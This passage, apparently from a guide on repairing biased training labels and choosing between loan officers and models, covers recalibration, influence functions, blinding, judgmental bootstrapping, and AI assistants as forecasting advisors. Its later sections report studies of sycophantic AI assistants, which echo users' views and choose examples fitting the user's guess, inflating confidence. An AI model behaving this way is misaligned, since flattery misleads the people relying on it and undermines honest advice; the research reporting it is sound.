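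Averaging doesn't solve this, because an average of cautious answers is still cautious. Suppose three annotators each notice a different faint sign of a blast, and each correctly raises the probability from 20% to 35%. Their average is 35%, but if the signs are independent, together they justify about 71%, because each roughly doubles the odds. The same pattern appeared in the data, where roughly three-quarters of the cells were blasts when the recalibrated answers averaged between about 29% and 43%. Recalibrating the average moved many of these cells above 50%, which cut misses to about 9% and raised false alarms only to about 3%.

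The researchers tested the crowd's correction only on probabilities that had already received the individual correction, so the experiment doesn't show whether a lender needs both stages. The simpler version, with one rule for the average, seems worth testing first.

#### What the models learned

The researchers trained image-recognition models on each set of labels and tested them against the true answers on images not used in training. The models' errors largely followed those of the labels. When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, models trained on yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the labels did. Unlike the network trained on sad and happy faces, these models therefore did not amplify the bias. Models trained on the labels with both corrections missed the fewest blasts. But every model's probabilities were less well calibrated than the labels it had learned from,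 so the lender should also check calibration after training.

Two features of the experiment limit what a lender can conclude from it. Doctors had established the right answer for every cell, but a lender has to pay a panel or wait for repayment to find out. Also, 20% is not very rare. With the same error rates on 10,000 applications, 100 of them fraudulent, a lender would catch 91 frauds but also flag 297 honest applicants, about three-quarters of everyone flagged. A lender with rarer cases has to choose its cutoff by weighing the cost of each kind of mistake.

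### Finding labels that look wrong

The repairs so far apply a general rule to all the judgements. The lender can also search for individual labels that are probably wrong and ask a panel to look at them again.

Confident Learning finds likely label errors by comparing each label with the prediction of a model trained only on other cases. Suppose the model gives applications that officers approved an average approval probability of 85%. If it gives 92% to an application that an officer denied, the denial is suspect. The method finds slips and one-off misjudgements better than shared bias, because the model learns shared bias too. If officers nearly always denied recent immigrants, the few approvals would look like the mistakes.

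Influence functions approach the problem from the other end, by starting with the model's errors and asking which training examples caused them. The exact answer would require removing each example in turn and retraining the model every time. A formula approximates the effect of giving training example *j* slightly more weight:

change in the error on test case *k* ≈ −(gradient for *k*) × (inverse Hessian) × (gradient for *j*)

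A gradient describes how the error on one case changes as the model's internal settings change. The Hessian describes how the overall training error curves around its lowest point, which determines how far the settings move when one example gains weight. A positive result means that the training example makes the model worse on that test case. The first examples to check are those that do this for many of the model's mistakes.

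Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, tested the idea on nearly 12,000 images of handwritten fours and nines, after relabelling a fifth of the nines as fours. With a suitable cutoff, the method flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones. It worked much less well on chest X-rays, where the researchers had relabelled a fifth of the patients who had fluid around their lungs as healthy. Wrong labels still tended to have higher scores, but many correct ones scored highly too. This may be partly because the model was larger, and the researchers had enough computing power to calculate the Hessian only for its last layer.

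Both tests were easier than a lender's problem in some ways. Four-fifths of the nines kept the right label, so the wrong ones stood out. The researchers also knew the right answers for their test cases. If a lender tests its model against its officers' own decisions, the method will identify whatever makes the model disagree with the officers, and may flag the fairest decisions in the file. The test cases therefore have to come from the gold standard.

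The lender should recheck flagged labels rather than delete or reverse them automatically. Applicants with unusual finances will attract more flags even when the officer was right, and deleting their files would leave the model with even fewer examples of such applicants. The panel should see flagged and unflagged applications mixed, without knowing which are which. Otherwise its members may look for mistakes in the flagged ones. Reviewing the unflagged ones also shows how many wrong labels the search missed.

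### Hiding what shouldn't matter

If the lender collects new judgements, it can prevent some errors by hiding the facts that cause them. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) gives the example of orchestras that asked musicians to audition behind a screen, which increased the proportion of women they hired. A lender can remove names, photographs and dates of birth from a file before an officer assesses it. This works even if officers don't notice their own bias.

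Other people's opinions are worth hiding too. Hertwig and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw an adviser's estimate before making their own gave estimates closer to it, and then took the agreement as a sign that the adviser was right. An officer giving a second opinion should therefore not see the first one. If the lender wants an officer to judge a file twice, she should not see her own earlier answer either. In a study of medical images, combining a person's two judgements worked better when the researchers turned the image upside down for the second, probably because fewer people recognised it.

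Hiding a fact from a model is less effective, because the model can often infer it from other data. The hospital software that underrated Black patients' needs didn't use race, and a postcode can reveal a lot about ethnicity. Officers can also guess ethnicity from a postcode, so the lender should look for such clues in the rest of the file. One check is to train a simple model to predict the hidden attribute from the remaining facts, since the blinding is incomplete if the model succeeds.

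Blinding can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Hertwig and colleagues describe research in which female defendants reoffend less often than male defendants with the same criminal history and age. A formula that predicts reoffending without considering sex therefore overstates women's risk, and courts that rely on it will detain more women than necessary. If the law forbids a lender to use sex in its decisions, the lender can still keep a separate record of it, where permitted, to check the results. If it deletes the information, it can't find out whether blinding worked.

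### Changing the target

None of these repairs will help if the labels measure the wrong thing. The hospital software's cost figures were accurate, so recalibrating or checking them would not have turned them into a measure of illness. A lender has a similar problem if its officers and senior staff share a prejudice, because no panel can then supply the right answer.

The lender can try out a new target before committing to it:

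1. Write down what the decision is supposed to achieve, such as lending to people who will repay in full.
2. List the recorded quantities that come close to it, such as full repayment, no missed payment in the first three years, or the amount of money lost.
3. Train a model on each, with the same applications and the same features.
4. Compare the applicants whom the models would approve, and look closely at those on whom they disagree.
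5. Among older loans with equal scores, check whether one group of borrowers repaid more often than another.

Repayment is the obvious label to use instead of approval, but it has the selective labels problem again. The lender will therefore need the methods for missing outcomes, or a few experimental loans. The first loans with a known result will be the ones that failed early. Repayment also depends partly on the interest rate. If officers charged some borrowers more than others for the same risk, those borrowers will have found it harder to repay, and a model trained on repayment will still learn part of the officers' bias.

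## Deciding whether the people or the algorithm should decide

Once a lender has corrected its records, it has to choose whether its officers or a model will decide new applications. A model trained on the officers' decisions may repeat their errors in every case. It may also make fewer errors than they do, because it is consistent from day to day, and it can reveal a pattern that nobody noticed in single decisions. The better choice depends on the particular model and officers, so the lender has to compare them.

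### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a formula or other fixed procedure combines them. Grove and Meehl later reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found that the mechanical method was almost always at least as accurate.

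Formulas are usually modestly more accurate than experts. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, put the advantage at about 10% on average across studies of health and behaviour. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of studies and the experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate, which still favours the formula if it is cheaper.

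These studies compare ways of combining facts, not ways of gathering them. An officer may be much better than software at noticing that a payslip looks forged, and a formula can then use that observation as an input. Meehl also described an exception. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Loan officers will sometimes know something equally decisive, but it is difficult to distinguish such knowledge from a hunch.

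### A model of the judge can beat the judge

A formula can be more accurate than an expert even when it is fitted only to that expert's judgements. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes the technique of the same name, in which a researcher fits a formula that predicts an expert's judgements from the information the expert used, then applies it consistently. The technique doesn't require data on outcomes, so it suits a lender that doesn't know whether the applicants it denied would have repaid. Armstrong reports three studies in which bootstrapping improved companies' production decisions.

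Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested the idea on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had used eleven scores from a personality questionnaire to judge how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg modelled each psychologist as the weighted sum of the scores that came closest to that psychologist's ratings. He then compared the psychologists' ratings and the models' outputs with the patients' diagnoses, which he had not used to build the models.

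| Source of the judgement | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Weighted sum fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

Goldberg's explanation is that boredom, fatigue and illness make people judge the same case differently on different days, while a formula always gives the same answer. But a weighted sum also loses any insight that depends on how facts combine, such as knowing that a large debt is harmless for someone with a secure job. Goldberg wrote down the condition under which the gain is larger than the loss:

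model's advantage = *G* × *Rₑ* × (1 − *Rₛ*) − *C* × √(1 − *Rₑ*²) × √(1 − *Rₛ*²)

The advantage is the model's correlation with the diagnosis minus the psychologist's. *Rₛ* measures how closely a weighted sum can reproduce the psychologist's ratings, and *Rₑ* how closely one can reproduce the diagnoses. *G* is the correlation between the outputs of those two sums. *C* is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, so it is above zero if the psychologist has some valid insight that a weighted sum can't express. With the average values from the study:

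0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23 − 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.072 − 0.046 = 0.026

The psychologists did have such insight, but the model gained more from being consistent than it lost by leaving that insight out. In a job where *C* is high, the model would be worse than the expert.

The expert may also contribute less to these models than it seems. Dawes (1972) reported in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that even linear models with random weights beat real judges, as long as each fact counted in the right direction. Most of the models' accuracy apparently came from knowing which facts matter and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes defended such "improper" models, whose weights aren't chosen to best fit the outcomes. A lender can build a simple benchmark by putting four or five obvious facts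 on a common scale and adding them up. The lender doesn't need an expensive model that can't beat that score on new loans.

### How much consistency is worth

Mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, so the gain from consistency is easy to calculate. Suppose officers overestimate the risk of default by 2 percentage points on average, and their estimates for the same application typically vary by 6 points around that average.

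| Source of the estimate | Bias | Noise (standard deviation) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 2 | 6 | 4 + 36 = 40 |
| Average of nine independent officers | 2 | 2 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Model that keeps the officers' bias and drops the noise | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Model with a larger bias of its own | 7 | 0 | 49 |

A model that copies the officers removes nine-tenths of the error without correcting their bias. Even a perfectly consistent model is worse than a single officer if its bias is above 6.3 points, the square root of 40. The average of nine officers does nearly as well as the copy, and the average of Goldberg's 29 psychologists did better than the typical model. Getting nine opinions on every application would be expensive, but for a few very large loans it may be a better choice than using a model.

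### Does "bias in" mean "bias out"?

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that whether a model trained on biased decisions is also biased depends on what it predicts and which cases it learns from. In some conditions the bias changes direction. These findings contradict the claim, often made by critics of automation, that such a model must be biased too ("bias in, bias out").

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans with identical files, and loan officers learn more about them in interviews. In each group, 40 people have a 90% chance of repaying, 40 have a 75% chance and 20 have a 50% chance. The officers approve men whose chance is at least 70%, but approve women only if their chance is at least 80%. They therefore approve 80 men, of whom 66 repay, and 40 women, of whom 36 repay. The lender could train three different models on these records.

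| What the model predicts | Cases it learns from | Score for men | Score for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment | Granted loans only | 82.5% | 90% |
| The officer's approval | All applications | 80% | 40% |
| Approval followed by repayment, so every denial counts as a failure | All applications | 66% | 36% |

The model that predicts repayment favours women because the officers approved only the safest women. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. By the same logic, if the officers had held women to a lower standard than men, this model would have scored women below men. The other two models inherit the officers' bias, because each woman's denial lowers the scores of women like her.

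The reversal doesn't make the repayment model fair, because the model overestimates everyone's chance of repaying, and women's most of all. The true repayment rate is 76% in both groups, so some women would get loans they can't repay. The reversal also requires that the officers know something useful that isn't in the file, that they are harsher on women because they set a higher bar rather than because they misread the evidence, and that the outcome is free of bias, which it wouldn't be if women paid higher interest. If the model can't use sex as an input, the gap may move in either direction, depending on which other applicants the extra women resemble.

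Rambachan and Roth tested their reasoning on records of street searches by New York police from 2008 to 2013. They hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model, to represent information that officers have but files lack, and discarded some searches to simulate officers with more or less bias against Black pedestrians. As the simulated bias grew, a model that predicted whether a search would find contraband rated fewer Black pedestrians as high-risk, while models that predicted whether officers would search someone, or counted everyone not searched as carrying no contraband, rated more. Because the researchers simulated the bias, the results support their theory but don't measure how biased the police were.

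#### Evidence from hiring

In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) studied a company that trained its hiring model in a way that inherits recruiters' bias. The model learned to predict which applicants for software jobs would receive an offer, and it counted everyone else as a failure, including people the recruiters had never interviewed. Such a model can still be less biased than the recruiters if their decisions were noisy enough.

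Suppose unconventional candidates pass the interview 60% of the time and conventional ones 20%. Recruiters choose between one candidate of each kind, and because of bias they pick the unconventional one only 30% of the time. The records then show offers for 18% of unconventional candidates (30% × 60%) and 14% of conventional ones (70% × 20%). The model learns to always choose the unconventional candidate, and the pass rate rises from 32% to 60%. If the recruiters had picked unconventional candidates only 20% of the time, the figures would be 12% and 16%. The model would then always choose the conventional candidate, and the pass rate would fall from 28% to 20%. The model learns from the times recruiters depart from their bias, as it would from a small experiment, so it can correct the bias only if they do so often enough.

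In the company's field experiment, the model scored about 40,000 applications and picked out roughly 800. A random half were guaranteed an interview, and recruiters screened the rest as usual. Neither the candidates nor the interviewers knew about the experiment. By comparing the two halves, Cowgill could estimate how well candidates did when the model picked them but the recruiters would have rejected them. These candidates passed the interview 37% of the time. They were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the model and the recruiters liked, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were also 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive.

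Most of the gain came from people without referrals, experience or degrees from elite colleges. The gain was largest for the kinds of candidate whom recruiters usually rejected but treated inconsistently, as the theory predicts. This is strong evidence that a model can improve on the people it learned from, but it comes from one job at one location of one company. The productivity measures were also rough, since they included the number of lines of code an employee added or deleted.

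Cowgill's result is consistent with Rambachan and Roth's. They compare models trained on the decisions of more biased and less biased people, whereas he compares a model with the people whose decisions it was trained on. A model can inherit some bias from those people and still be less biased than they are.

Noise in who gets a loan helps a model that learns from repayment, because some unusual applicants get loans and the model can learn whether they repay. The advice to reduce noise before using officers' decisions as labels applies when the model learns only from those decisions. In that case, noise adds no information about repayment and makes the labels less reliable.

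### The case against automating

Even an accurate model can concentrate its errors on a small group of applicants. A model that is exactly right about 90% of applicants but overestimates the risk of the other 10% by 20 points has a mean squared error of 40 and an average bias of 2 points, the same as the single officer in the earlier example. But the officer's errors are scattered over all applicants, while the model's fall on the same tenth every time they apply. A concentrated error is easier to correct once somebody has found it, because one change to the model fixes it for everyone. Finding it requires outcomes or gold-standard cases for those applicants, and somebody has to think of checking them.

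The problem grows if many lenders buy the same model. Suppose officers at three lenders each wrongly deny 20% of creditworthy applicants, independently. All three would turn away only 0.8% of those applicants. If the lenders instead share a model that wrongly denies 20% of them, all three would turn away the same 20%. Real officers' mistakes aren't independent, so the true difference is smaller, but applying to several lenders helps only when their decisions can differ. A regulator could look for shared mistakes by sending the same test applications to several lenders.

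Automation also takes away second chances. In the example where recruiters picked unconventional candidates 20% of the time, automation reduced those candidates' chances to zero. The company would also stop learning about them, since no more of them would get interviews. Inconsistent human judgement is a poor way to provide second chances, because a loan officer's mood can get a good application rejected as easily as accepted. A lender can keep the benefit without the arbitrariness by granting small loans to a random few of the people its model would deny. Similarly, Cowgill argues that employers learn more from deliberate hiring experiments than from accidental ones.

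Opacity is a serious objection to using an algorithm when outsiders can't test it. Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds* reports on language models that preferred résumés with names common among Black people less than 10% of the time. It also reports that most commercial résumé screeners of this kind are closed to researchers. A lender should therefore not buy a model it can't test on its own cases.

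Publishing the code wouldn't be enough to show a model's effects, though. Cowgill found that the weights in the hiring model often suggested the opposite of its actual effects. A model can penalise inexperience and still help inexperienced candidates if recruiters had penalised it more. Officers' reasoning is also opaque and, unlike a model, an officer can't be retested on a thousand altered files to see what changes the decision.

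The right to appeal to a person may be of little use. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) warns that reviewers may "rubber stamp" a decision because they lack the time, context or skills to do anything else, or because following the computer protects them from blame. A useful appeal needs a reviewer who judges the file before seeing the score and has the authority to reverse the decision. The lender should also have reviewers check some denials that nobody appealed.

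The lender can't rely on applicants to report wrong denials. According to *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, most people want a human to decide who gets what, although they expect an AI to be more impartial. But *For Me or Against Me?* found in four studies that people thought bad news was fairer, and accepted it more readily, when an AI made the decision. This acceptance is convenient for the lender, but an applicant who accepts a wrong denial won't point out the mistake.

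### Using a model as a mirror

A lender can also build a model of its officers to get around the bias blind spot, without letting the model make decisions. The blind spot arises partly because people judge themselves and others on different evidence. Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* gives the example of someone who organises a panel and invites only men. The organiser remembers not thinking about gender and concludes that it played no part. The audience can't see what the organiser was thinking, so it judges by the all-male panel.

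Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, in *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024), asked whether people judge bias in an algorithm as they judge it in themselves or as they judge it in others. They ran nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants. In the first, participants rated how likely they were to rent Airbnb listings, each showing a star rating and a host's name that was distinctively African American or distinctively white. The researchers then explained how a host's race might affect ratings of rental likelihood, showed participants a set of these ratings, and asked them to judge from 1 to 7 how likely it was that bias had influenced the ratings.

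Some participants saw their own ratings and knew it. Others saw their own ratings but believed they came from an algorithm or another person. Another group saw the ratings of a real algorithm trained on their own. People saw more bias in ratings they attributed to an algorithm than in ratings they knew were their own, even when the ratings were identical. They saw about as much bias in the algorithm's ratings as in another person's.

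Similar experiments with drivers for a ride-hailing company gave the same result for gender, age and attractiveness. Morewedge (2024), in *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, adds that the result held for participants who belonged to the disadvantaged group. It also held when people could earn a bonus by matching the assessment of someone else who had seen the same ratings, so they weren't just trying to make themselves look good.

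General distrust of algorithms is unlikely to explain this result. Participants thought race had influenced the algorithm more than it had influenced them, but they saw no such difference for star ratings, which are a respectable reason to choose a listing. The effect was strongest among people with the largest bias blind spot. The researchers conclude that people excuse themselves partly because they judge themselves by their own thoughts and partly because admitting to prejudice is unpleasant.

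In the last experiment, everyone saw their own ratings and could correct them. People who believed that an algorithm had produced the ratings made more corrections, which made the ratings less biased. This matters because the earlier experiments show only that people judged identical ratings differently, not which judgement was more accurate.

#### Trying it with a team

A lender doesn't need to deceive anyone to use this, since the effect also appeared with real algorithms. It could proceed as follows:

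1. Train a model to predict the team's approvals. The attribute under suspicion should be one of its inputs, where the law allows, because the aim is to reveal the attribute's effect.
2. Run the model on pairs of borderline files that differ only in that attribute. It might approve 74% of applicants from most districts but 62% of otherwise identical applicants from the district with the notorious default.
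3. Tell the officers that the model learned from their decisions. Lima et al. (2025) note that people can't understand how algorithms perpetuate injustice without knowing this, and officers who don't know it may just blame the software.
4. Ask each officer to write down, before any discussion, what explains the gap and which decisions should change.
5. Give the officers matched files to confirm that they have the bias. A model can exaggerate a bias or add its own, so the mirror may distort.

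The experiments don't show that anybody's later judgements improved. Participants corrected ratings they had already made, after the researchers had told them which bias to look for. They were also choosing imaginary rentals, with much less at stake than in a loan decision. Morewedge told Advanced Science News, in *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own* (2024), that the work is at an early stage, though he thinks it could become part of debiasing training. A lender that tries it should test it with the same kind of randomised trial as a training course.

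### Automate, advise or leave alone

The lender should first compare individual officers, the average of several officers' judgements, a simple score and the proposed model on the same new cases. The cases should include applicants whom officers would have denied, and the lender should break down the errors by group. How well the model reproduces past decisions is a poor guide to which should decide. Cowgill shows that a model fits past decisions best where people were consistent, which is also where it is least likely to unlearn their bias.

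| Choice | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Let the model decide | There are many similar cases. The lender can check outcomes that don't depend on the officers' opinions. The model makes fewer and less harmful errors than the best human alternative, including for small groups. Wrong decisions are reversible, and appeals work. |
| Let the model advise a person | Officers know relevant things that the file lacks, and a trial shows that officer and model together do better than the model alone. |
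| Leave the decision to people | Cases are few or conditions are changing fast, people disagree about what the decision is for, or nobody has a trustworthy standard to test a model against. |

Having the model advise a person needs as much evidence as full automation, even though it seems like a safe compromise. In Cowgill's study, recruiters who saw the model's judgement deferred to it, and he found no group of candidates for whom human judgement was better. A lender in that position would be paying loan officers to agree with the model. A lender can test whether this is happening by recording each officer's decision before and after the officer sees the score, then checking whether the changes improved the decisions.

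When people keep the decision, they can still improve how they make it. Officers can start from base rates, judge files without names, average their opinions on difficult cases, and use a simple score as a check. A lender can also choose differently for different loans. It might automate small loans to existing customers, where it has thousands of outcomes and a mistake costs little. It might use a model to advise on mortgages, and leave loans to new kinds of business to a few officers who judge each application separately.

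## Using an AI assistant to improve a person's judgement

A lender that leaves mortgage decisions to its officers can still help them make those decisions. A scoring model gives an officer a number, while an AI assistant (here, a large language model that she can question in ordinary language) can also look up how similar loans turned out, argue against her provisional decision and explain its own estimate. Unlike a training course, it doesn't rely on her remembering a lesson months later. But the result depends on how she asks, because the assistant will tend to agree with her if her question reveals her view.

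### Four kinds of help

| What the officer asks for | Bias it mainly addresses | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How often similar loans default | Availability | The assistant invents a figure, or uses the wrong group of loans |
| The best case against her provisional decision | Confirmation bias | The objections are weak, and she finds them easy to dismiss |
| Questions about her reasons and what she may have missed | Overconfidence | She gets better at defending her first view and ends up surer of it |
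| The assistant's own forecast | Any of the three, if it forecasts better than she does | She copies the assistant, or it copies her |

The base rate is the safest thing to ask the assistant for, because she can check it against the lender's records. If the assistant can't access those records, it will probably find a national figure, which describes borrowers who passed other lenders' checks.

When an officer asks the assistant for the opposing case, it does part of the work of considering the opposite. This could help her if she finds it hard to think of objections herself. The assistant's own forecast could help the most, but only if it is accurate and she knows how much weight to give it.

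### An early experiment with forecasters

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested AI assistants with 991 people in November 2023. Participants answered six questions about the end of that year, such as how many commercial flights would operate on 31 December. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three assistants. Two used GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the best models. One of these had instructions to act as a superforecaster (a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments), starting from base rates and weighing the evidence on both sides. The other had instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model with instructions not to forecast.

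| Assistant | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model that gave no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| "Superforecaster" | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Overconfident | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The superforecaster assistant reduced errors by 24% compared with the control group, and the overconfident assistant reduced them by 28%. The difference between these figures could easily be due to chance.

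People can't have gained simply by copying good forecasts. When the researchers put the questions directly to the two assistants, the overconfident one was further from the truth on all six. It overestimated the number of flights by 46% and the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea by 471%, while the other assistant's estimates were 4% too low and 20% too high, respectively. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty made people think more carefully. Another possible explanation is that even an inaccurate figure helped. Somebody who has no idea whether the world has ten thousand or a million flights a day will do better with a figure that is 46% too high than with none. On that question, the people with the overconfident assistant had the smallest errors. A loan officer already knows roughly how often loans default, so she would gain less from a rough figure.

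The comparison between the two assistants depended on one question, about the computing power of the bitcoin network. Many participants seem to have confused this with the price of a bitcoin, and their answers were far too low. Those with the overconfident assistant gave much higher answers, which happened to be closer to the correct value. Without this question, the superforecaster assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain (p = .024). This is consistent with good advice helping more than bad advice, but the researchers dropped the question only after seeing the data, so the result needs repeating.

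With the same question left out, the overconfident assistant still made individuals more accurate, but the error for the group's median forecast was 0.28, compared with 0.15 in the control group. This is probably because the assistant pushed many people in the same direction, so their errors no longer cancelled out. A lender that averages several officers' opinions could lose some of the benefit of doing so if the officers all consult the same assistant.

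The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show that either assistant was better than none. The models have also changed a lot since then. Schoenegger and Park had found earlier in 2023 that GPT-4 alone did not reliably beat a forecaster who always answered 50%.

### How well AI forecasts in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. In October 2025, its *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower is better. The models had already overtaken the typical member of the public. Early in 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would catch up with superforecasters in November. AI seems to have caught up sooner. By July, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google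 DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

The comparison is indirect, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems answered later questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, which adds uncertainty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also objects that one system will eventually win by luck if enough take the test, and that many questions favour software that can look up data. *Not So Fast*, also from Good Judgment, points out that even the questions meant to require judgement included whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but these objections are reasonable.

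In a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, which avoids the problem of comparing AI with old human forecasts. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, so the quality of the bots also mattered.

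Neither people nor AI systems clearly beat prediction markets, where many people bet on the outcome. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed the ForecastBench questions for which forecasters received a market price. None of the 527 forecasters tested by August reliably beat that price after a correction for the number of tests. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four leading models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market. The four models chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches. Some of that agreement must come from obvious favourites, but it suggests that a person who asks a second chatbot will often get the same answer.

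These results show that the best AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best people. Most of those systems are specialised, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general chatbots are about six months behind them. He also reports that a year earlier, AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does. The experts he consulted thought that AI systems were still worse at these than top superforecasters. Lenders often ask such questions, for instance whether a borrower would repay if the interest rate were 9% instead of 12%.

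Loans also differ from elections and football matches because there is no betting market on a particular restaurant and little public information about it. An AI system that forecasts world events well may therefore have no such advantage on a loan file. The lender has to test the system on its own loans, preferably ones whose outcomes became known after the model's training ended, because a model trained on data from the pandemic would assess a 2019 application with information that was unavailable at the time.

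#### Using a forecast that is unwelcome

An AI forecast is quick and cheap. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports one from a system built by the company FutureSearch, on the chance that colds would become half as common by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and put the chance at 7%. A rival system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, but this agreement doesn't show that the forecasts were right.

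The author then asked the two systems about an international treaty he hoped for, and they gave it chances of 1% and 2.2%. He decided that they weren't good at this kind of question. He may be right, but he admits that he rejected the systems the first time they seriously challenged his views. An officer can do the same with every forecast she dislikes. If she decides beforehand which kinds of loan she will trust the assistant on, her judgement of its reliability can't depend on its answer.

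### When an assistant agrees too readily

Assistants learn some of their sycophancy from people who prefer answers that match their own views. The results of two experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on how much harm sycophancy does.

#### How agreement misleads a careful person

Batista and Griffiths argue that a sycophantic assistant can mislead even someone who has no wish to be proved right. In the earlier example of payslip fraud, an officer suspects one employer, but a broker may instead be forging payslips from twelve employers, all equally often. The officer has found one forgery, which names the employer she suspects, and thinks the two explanations equally likely. She asks an assistant to find three more forgeries, and all three name the same employer.

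If the assistant picked them at random from all the forgeries, this is strong evidence. Each one was certain to name that employer under the first explanation but had only a 1 in 12 chance under the second. Each multiplies the odds by 12, so three make the first explanation 1,728 times as likely. But if the assistant searched only that employer's payslips because she had mentioned the name, she would have seen the same three forgeries under either explanation, so the odds should still be even. Her arithmetic was correct, but she was wrong about how the assistant chose its examples.

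Batista and Griffiths prove a general version using Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief:

new belief in *h* = *p*(*d* | *h*) × *p*(*h*) / *p*(*d*)

Here *h* is a possible explanation, *d* is the example that the assistant gives, and *p*(*d*) is how likely the user thought that example was before seeing it. Suppose users state each explanation as often as they believe it, so they mention one they think 30% likely 30% of the time. A sycophantic assistant that builds its examples around what they mention will then produce each example with probability *p*(*d*). The average new belief is therefore the new belief after each example, multiplied by *p*(*d*) and added up over all possible examples. This cancels the *p*(*d*) that Bayes' rule divides by, and what remains adds up to *p*(*h*), the belief users started with. Users as a group therefore get no closer to the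 truth, but an individual user who keeps receiving examples built around the same guess becomes more and more certain of it.

They tested this with their version of the 2-4-6 task, in which an AI agent chose the examples. One group used an ordinary chatbot, GPT-5.1, which had no instructions about which examples to choose.

| How the AI chose its examples | People who found the rule | Change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
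|---|---|---|
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random, from sets that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose examples always fitted their guess, and also became more confident. The share of people who found the rule differed between those given fitting examples and those given contradicting ones, but this difference could be due to chance (p = .143).

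Uneven dropout doesn't explain the advantage of random examples. In the group given random examples, 16.1% of people never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the group given examples that fitted their guess. Even if a sixth of the random-examples group left and none of them would have found the rule, the share who found it would only fall from 29.5% to about 25%, four times the share among people who used the ordinary chatbot.

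#### A sycophantic assistant that brought people together

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten tasks each, from a set of 30 that included investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Random assignment determined whether they then chatted with an AI assistant or went straight to their decision.

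The assistant was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Yet after chatting, people with opposite leanings were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who hadn't chatted. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82.3% expected the assistant to push people further apart.

People can converge on a wrong answer, but on tasks with a correct answer, chatting also made people more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. A third group used an assistant instructed to be even more sycophantic. Their decisions converged less, though they did not end up further apart than those of people who hadn't chatted.

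#### Why the results differ

| | Batista and Griffiths | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI supplied | Examples, which were the only new evidence | Facts and arguments, including some on the other side |
| Compared with | Other ways of choosing examples | No chat |
| What they measured | Finding a hidden rule, and confidence in a guess | Decisions, accuracy and confidence |

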